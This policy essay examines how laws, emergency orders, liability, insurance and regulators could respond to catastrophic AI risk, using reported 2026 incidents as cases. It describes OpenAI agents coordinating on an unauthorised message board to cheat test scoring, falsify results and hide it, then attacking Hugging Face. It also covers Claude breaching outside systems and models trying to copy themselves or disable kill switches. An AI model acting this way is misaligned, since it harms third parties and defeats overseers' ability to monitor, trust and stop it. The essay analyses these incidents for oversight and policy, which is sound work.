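| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

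OpenAI made a public statement eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of computers in under 13 hours, on a weekend. Hugging Face's own security team, helped by AI, detected and stopped them, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged.

If FRONTIER's 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control had run from the discovery on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. If it had run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. OpenAI admits that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

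A report on 8 July would not have guaranteed an emergency order. The secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, but the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, and even the completed attack killed nobody. From 13 to 20 July, the government could not have stopped the model responsible, because an emergency order must name a developer and a model. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but nobody knew which developer or model was involved.

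Good evidence took even longer to arrive. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. A provisional order issued on 21 July would have lapsed on 4 September, leaving a secretary who waited for that account nine days to use it. If OpenAI had requested a hearing at once, the secretary would have had to decide by 20 August, before the account came out. Section 8 includes no power to subpoena evidence, although the Under Secretary could order a special assessment of a very large developer.

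Outside investigators could help if they had enough access. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work by three investigators at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some also tried to hide the cheating. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents deliberately produced false results, though these were trial runs and easy to notice. The investigators saw no sign that agents had altered the original transcripts.

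A written finding would depend on records like these, and a more capable model might be better at falsifying them. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether its planned repairs were good enough. A secretary deciding whether to renew a suspension would need to know all three.

Stopping a model also takes time, even when its developer wants to stop it. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took until 25 July to halt all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

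### Incidents that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how Claude came to attack three outside organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environment had mistakenly left it connected.

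The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

The cases involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it decided to check all of them, the review took about a day. It later went through 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find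 four models*.

A 72-hour reporting rule would have made little difference here, because the clock starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic could have complied in full by filing its report on 27 July, three months after the earliest case. A duty to screen every high-risk run would have helped much more.

Some harm happens too fast for any government order to stop it. In one of the three cases, Claude put malicious software on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the website's automatic security removed it. In another case, a newer model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself, but only after it had broken in. Monitoring that can end a run immediately would protect people better against such incidents than faster orders from the secretary would.

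### Legal deadlines and new models

The secretary would have FRONTIER's emergency power as soon as the bill became law, but at first would have little information for deciding when to use it. The channel for incident reports might not open for 180 days, which is also the deadline for the rules on safety frameworks and IVOs. The first compliance audits would not be due for a year.

Companies release models much faster than that, as Google did with its four Gemini 4 models in a single autumn. A yearly audit of such a company would mostly cover models it had already replaced. IVOs could keep up better because they have one week to correct an outdated judgement.

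An emergency order binds only one developer. By the end of a 90-day suspension, a close rival might have built an equally dangerous model, and the secretary would need separate evidence and a separate order to stop it.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The Trump administration has already used an older law to suspend two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from using them. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

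According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use against AI models unprecedented and notes that the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

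Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models. The government can therefore stop a public product within hours if the developer obeys. But the order concerned access by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have continued to train and use the models internally. A similar order would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside the company. The department ended the suspension on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

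Anthropic understood that officials had acted because they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It examined a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government did not publish the order or its reasons. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out. None of this proves a political motive, but officials could have sent the same letter whether they were acting honestly or trying to punish the company.

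Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. FRONTIER would provide much of this by requiring the secretary to give reasons, share the evidence with the developer and notify Congress. Yet the bill might not prevent a repeat of June. Its ban on other methods covers only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials who cited a lesser threat to national security could still send another export-control letter. Congress could fix this by requiring the same procedure for every order that restricts a model on safety grounds.

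### What the Constitution allows

A developer might challenge an emergency order under the First Amendment, which protects speech, or the Fifth, which guarantees due process. FRONTIER would keep all legal challenges except constitutional claims out of court until the secretary issued a final order.

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the court held that a licensing system must provide a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and that the censor must prove its case. A federal appeals panel used similar reasoning in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) to strike down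 a licensing rule for exporting encryption source code. The appeals court later withdrew that decision and agreed to rehear the case, so the decision is not binding precedent.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, resembles publishing source code, whereas breaking into a company's computers is conduct, even if software does it. The government could therefore defend a suspension more easily if it was aimed at hacking than if it was aimed at what a chatbot tells its users. A licence requirement for all advanced AI, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be harder to defend because it would also hold back models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. FRONTIER's narrow trigger helps the government in court but makes the power harder to use early.

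Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property, except in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy, without a hearing, food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A provisional order would rest on the same reasoning. Its weak point is that the developer's hearing would be before the secretary who issued the order, or an officer the secretary picked, and for up to 45 days no judge could assess the strength of the evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would require a court order instead, which protects the developer better but could take longer.

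Courts are also wary of laws that hand government power to private bodies. This is a good reason to let IVOs refer cases but leave the decision to the secretary.

### Acting before the danger is imminent

The June suspension is a reason to require imminence, because officials shut down a popular product on evidence that its developer thought trivial. But imminence is a poor test when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose a 90-day suspension costs $10 billion, and officials value each life at $10 million. The suspension is worth its cost if it removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. Few judges would call a disaster with those odds imminent. But officials who acted at those odds would suspend 999 harmless models for every dangerous one, and companies and voters might soon stop tolerating the orders.

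The AI Kill Switch Act uses a different trigger. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident" (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). An incident would qualify if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It would also qualify, even if nobody was hurt, if the system had resisted being shut down, hidden its abilities from a monitor or pursued a goal that its developer did not intend.

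The Kill Switch Act's threshold is much lower than FRONTIER's. It would let an official act against a small failure, but only after the failure had happened, whereas FRONTIER would let an official act in advance against an enormous danger. The Kill Switch Act's approach suits AI better as long as small failures come first, but it would be useless if the first failure was the catastrophe.

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The department would consider requiring milder options too, such as slowing a system or returning to an earlier version, because a secretary might hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals or power companies depended on. The department would have to verify that companies obeyed its orders, and a company that defied one could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Unlike FRONTIER's orders,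 these would have no expiry date, so a company might have to appeal to end one.

The act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the July attack on Hugging Face was exempt. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably did not have such a case in mind. The agents' behaviour in May might have counted, because some of it happened in training. Companies would still have 15 days to report any incident that counted. A report on the internet access of 26 May would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack, but a report on the discovery of 5 July would have been due a week after the attack ended. The act also does not cover companies that offer no AI to outsiders, however capable their internal models are.

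A shutdown order might not work on a very capable model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. People would have to use the switch on a superintelligence before it could resist, perhaps before it did anything that counted as an incident. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, FRONTIER could also prevent the homeland security secretary from acting on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does not expressly refer to section 8.

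Congress could avoid some of these problems with an automatic hold. After any unexplained escape, a developer would have to isolate the model and stop similar tests until an outside investigator understood the cause. Like Amodei's waiting period, the hold would not depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after the 5 July discovery, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A two-week hold would have stopped those tests until 19 July, nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

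Developers would have a reason not to call something an escape, and a hold would delay tests they need to make models safer. The delay might still be bearable. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks to build better monitoring, and most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

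## Whether fines and lawsuits can deter a catastrophe

Unlike emergency orders, fines and lawsuits can work even if no official learns of the danger in time, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to prevent it.

A company can't pay more than it is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, because no court can collect the rest. In the version of the model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), a person chooses the level of care x that minimises x + p(x) × min(y, h), where p(x) is the probability of an accident, y is the person's assets and h is the harm. The best choice for society would minimise x + p(x) × h. When people's assets are smaller than the harm, they take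 too little care and engage in some activities that do more harm than good.

Suppose a laboratory worth $2 billion could cause an accident costing $100 billion. Spending $30 million on precautions could cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society's expected loss would fall by $1 billion, but the laboratory's would fall by only $20 million, so it would skip the precautions.

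The gap is far wider for extinction. At $13 million a life, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, eight billion deaths would cost about $10^17. That is about 60,000 times the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic was worth after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. If such a company ran a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, its expected loss would be $17.5 billion, while society's would be about $10^15. Nobody would be left to sue, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The company's executives would die too, so they already have a strong reason to avoid extinction. If they go ahead because they consider the risk negligible, the threat of a lawsuit would do almost nothing more to deter them.

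The largest companies can pay for smaller disasters. At the same value per life, $1.75 trillion would cover about 135,000 deaths, though a company's shares would fall sharply after a disaster on that scale. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, found in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the technology giants could survive a $20 billion liability but many startups could not. He concluded that competition and overconfidence distort companies' decisions more than their inability to pay does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, bigger penalties would change companies' behavior less than Shavell's model predicts.

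### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's securities filing put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company would quickly take in enough to cover most fines.

| Highest penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER, most violations | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes of each day |
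| FRONTIER, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 78 minutes of each day |
| EU AI Act, on turnover of $68 billion a year | $2 billion | 11 days |

The EU's fine looks the most serious, but the AI Act bases it on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that pace, a full year's revenue would be $5.6 billion, and a 3 percent fine would be $168 million, less than the company's current daily revenue.

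Despite that revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a fine of $10 million a day throughout would have added $920 million to it. Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. Filing an incident report late saves almost nothing, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to make companies file on time. But suppose a company could raise its revenue by 20 percent by releasing a model before an assessor had finished evaluating it. For Anthropic, that would be an extra $37 million a day, and a fine of $10 million a day would leave most of the gain. If regulators caught only one violation in ten, a single $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $100,000.

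*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that SB 53's $1 million limit on fines applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people. Victims could still sue for damages under ordinary law, and the damages could be far larger than the fine.

### Strict liability and prison

In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove when nobody knows what precautions would make a model safe. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that they should extend it to advanced AI, but concedes that courts have traditionally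 looked for a risk of injury or property damage, so a risk of data theft might not qualify.

Weil adds that negligence law encourages companies to adopt only well-established precautions, while strict liability rewards them for finding better ones. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have. The extra cost could leave the public worse off even if AI became somewhat safer.

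Strict liability also doesn't raise the limit on what a company can pay, and it can give the company less reason to take precautions than negligence law does. Suppose the $2 billion laboratory can spend $30 million on precautions that cut its chance of a ruinous accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a court would find it negligent for skipping them, skipping them has an expected cost of $40 million. Taking them costs only $30 million, because the laboratory would then owe nothing after an accident. Under strict liability, it would owe damages either way, so taking the precautions has an expected cost of $50 million ($30 million plus 1 percent of $2 billion), and skipping them is cheaper at $40 million. Negligence law has this advantage only when a court can say which precautions were reasonable, and for superintelligence nobody can yet.

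Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who don't have enough money to lose. FRONTIER would allow prison for defying an emergency order. Prison threatens an executive whatever the company is worth, and a prosecutor can act before anyone has died. In a civil suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and wilful conduct", though for harm to Floridians rather than for a possible catastrophe.

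The threat of prison is most useful against disobedience and lying, which leave evidence. It would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI says its staff misunderstood the warnings. The threat might also discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, mainly proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while there are still people alive to collect damages. A company would pay after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, $10 million in all.

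The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for harm and make the company pay for the danger it created.

American law does not currently allow these punitive awards, which would be 200 times the compensation. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy due process. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

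A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and have to make them earlier. By the time of a trial, the jury would have seen how the system failed.

If the possible catastrophe is extinction, near-miss damages, like other damages, are limited by what the company can pay. A 0.2 percent chance of $10^17 in harm is an expected loss of $200 trillion, more than 100 times what Anthropic was worth. Any risk above about 1 in 60,000 would justify an award large enough to bankrupt the company. The threat of bankruptcy would be a deterrent, since courts would still exist after a near miss to enforce the award, but it would give the company no further financial reason to prefer a risk of 1 in 50,000 to a risk of 1 in 50.

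The proposal also depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten deployments with this level of risk led to a lawsuit, the company in Weil's example would expect to pay $200 million per deployment for a risk worth $2 billion, so courts would have to multiply the award by ten. Weil accepts that the plan would not work well if companies expected few near misses, and that they might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. A developer could, for example, train a model to stop telling the clumsy lies that people catch, but leave the aims behind those lies unchanged. He would therefore tie the damages to how closely the accident is connected to the larger risk.

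### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay before anything went wrong. In an example from Shavell's 2005 paper, a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person can lose only $100,000, so their expected loss is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which brings the person's costs closer to the expected harm. An insurer that can observe how careful its customers are can charge the careful ones less. If it can't, customers may become less careful because the insurer will pay for the harm they cause.

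Insurers have struggled to tell how careful companies are about cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers relied on questionnaires and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little discount. After an attack, some of the lawyers whom insurers supplied did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. AI risks may be even harder to assess. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones. Most of the risk from agents currently falls under policies that neither mention it nor charge for it.

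Trout thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could still work. Only the few leading developers would have to carry cover, at least $2 billion of it for specific catastrophes, and they could not buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so Trout would push the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would then have a reason to watch the others. His model is the nuclear industry, where a specialised insurer employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects power plants.

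Even at a steep premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about a day's revenue for Anthropic. The insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover would matter more than the price. Weil would require more cover as models became more capable. A company that could neither buy it nor find the capital to insure itself could not release its model, so the requirement would amount to a licence granted by insurers.

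But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond its own assets. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion, roughly one five-millionth of the cost of extinction. He calls extinction uninsurable but expects precautions against lesser catastrophes to make it less likely too. Better security and monitoring could plausibly do so, but insurance is less likely to help against a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because the insurer would see no losses until then and might even lower the premium.

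Governments could cover the losses that insurers won't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for nuclear power by combining private insurance with a federal backstop. Weil opposes copying the act because it also capped what operators had to pay. He argues that developers should bear the whole risk of arbitrarily capable AI because nobody knows how to make it safe, whereas engineers do know how to make a reactor safe.

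### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case will test whether a company can be liable for an incident that killed nobody but serves as a warning. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit mainly claims that inadequate security and monitoring created a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large) and that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment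 was flawed.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of the 80 known incidents Bonta refers to were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, and there were a million of them, the company would owe $2.5 billion.

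The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require secure testing and constant monitoring, and punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. This would give California some of the power over unreleased models that SB 53 does not provide, but only over one company and only after an attack.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The case is only weeks old, and defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so a ruling on Bonta's legal theory is unlikely before 2027.

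### Combining lawsuits with regulation

Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, with other rules filling the gaps. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom he was answering, would use liability mainly to fill gaps until legislators pass proper regulation. But Weil also sees a case for direct rules on models that anyone can download, and on security against foreign governments that might steal a model, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Shavell thought that each remedy for the judgment-proof problem was imperfect and that a combination would probably be best.

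For superintelligence, the case for putting regulation first is stronger. Courts can make a company pay for a data breach, or even for thousands of deaths, but the most feared harms would exceed its assets or leave nobody alive to sue. Only a rule that applies beforehand can prevent those harms. Lawsuits are still useful for dangers that legislators did not foresee, and they can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator thought to request. Regulation can also help lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff defend SB 53's emphasis on reporting partly because insurers and governments need the data to judge which safeguards work.

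FRONTIER would allow both. Rep. Trahan's office says the act's limits on state AI rules would leave in place laws that apply to businesses generally. A company could therefore comply with the whole act and still face a suit like California's.

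## Whether regulators can know enough to judge

Emergency orders, insurance premiums and damages for near misses all depend on an estimate of how dangerous a model is. Regulators could get the estimate wrong because they employ too few experts, because developers show them too little, or because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. A bigger budget would help with hiring and a stronger law could make developers show more, but regulators would still have no way to measure the danger until scientists develop one.

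### Staff, budgets and pay

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents and inspect its models, but it also needs people who can understand what it finds. In mid-2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

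Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models but cannot regulate them. CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

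| Office | Staff | Funding | Pay for specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 | €46.5 million (2025 estimate) | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| US center | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million a year | About $195,000 |

The European funding and pay figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The AI Security Institute publishes its budget and technical headcount, and its salaries appear in a 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the British and American headcounts. The American salary is the top of the ordinary federal scale, which the think tank IFP used to estimate the center's costs.

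Technical staff at a leading developer can easily earn more than $1 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in an amount equal to the American center's annual budget every 78 minutes.

All three offices look small for their tasks, even though a regulator needs fewer people than a developer because it only has to check the developer's work. IFP estimates that the American center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain is adding £120 million to its institute's funding, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

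In Brussels, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had a combined staff of 71 in the summer. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, considers 200 the minimum. These officials also work on issues other than catastrophic risk. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, asking frontier developers about safety and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

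Low pay is only one reason governments struggle to hire. The Commission employs only EU citizens, tries to balance nationalities, and takes months to make an offer, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. An EU competition for 240 AI specialists closed to applicants in October 2026. insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* reports that pay starts at €8,911 a month and candidates must sit tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning before anyone examines their knowledge of AI.

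Britain has avoided some of these problems. Its institute accepts most nationalities, and a technical allowance nearly doubles the base salary of its most senior researchers. But Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, says security clearance can keep out experts who have not lived in Britain for long. He adds in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that hiding applicants' names can make it harder to recognise rare talent.

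Politics has also been an obstacle in Washington. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the center still has no permanent leader. In June officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after that instruction, but AP found in November that the center had stopped publishing its safety research. The center may still be advising officials well in private, but outsiders cannot check.

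### Conversing with specialists and doing their work

Headcounts also don't show differences in what experts can do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "interactional expertise", the ability to talk competently with specialists, from "contributory expertise", the ability to do their work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he could not do their research. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to identify which answers were the physicist's. Seven of them could not decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

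An official with Collins's kind of knowledge could read a developer's safety report, ask good questions and notice an evasive answer. That would often be enough to enforce a disclosure law. To find a danger that the developer had missed, the official would have to design new experiments and run them on the model. The British institute advertises for researchers to do this work, including inventing new attacks on a model's safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that the institute found, but none that the American center found, even though the center has some of Washington's strongest technical staff.

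### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that is short of experts can rely on experts who work in the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, supervised by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading had caused a program called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and to move the horizontal tail by at most about 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided how to train pilots let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and they did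 not learn of the extension until after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

The FAA employed capable engineers, but they judged an earlier version of the system. Frontier developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so an AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. The House transportation committee's 2020 report also cites an internal survey of Boeing's designated staff in which 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure".

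Still, commercial flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on borrowed experts. After the crashes, Congress kept the arrangement but required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. A similar rule for AI could require developers to report every change that might invalidate an earlier assessment, including changes to a model's safeguards and to the tools it can use.

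### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators do not work for the developer, so they should be more independent than Boeing's designated staff. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.

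Access had begun to improve before the break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman then did the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and in October it gave six METR researchers employee-level access.

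OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

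These are the right claims to test, because a model that secretly worked against its developer could defeat most other precautions. The team can examine selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged incidents, and can talk to researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reproduces the terms and welcomes the choice of organisations, but concludes that OpenAI has not given them the employee-level access Altman promised.

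OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, since a rival could copy a training method and a criminal could exploit a description of a weak safeguard.

The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds this in the logs, it can publish it. Otherwise, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the refusal but cannot reveal what the engineer said.

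Evaluators also depend heavily on people who will mention a problem before it appears in any document, and employees may hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* gives both accounts). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

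METR's six-person team cannot examine everything, even with complete access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell compares the team unfavourably with the examiners at large banks, who have more staff and decades of practice. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its own incidents. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 450 years to read them all, so the team has to choose what to read or use AI to choose.

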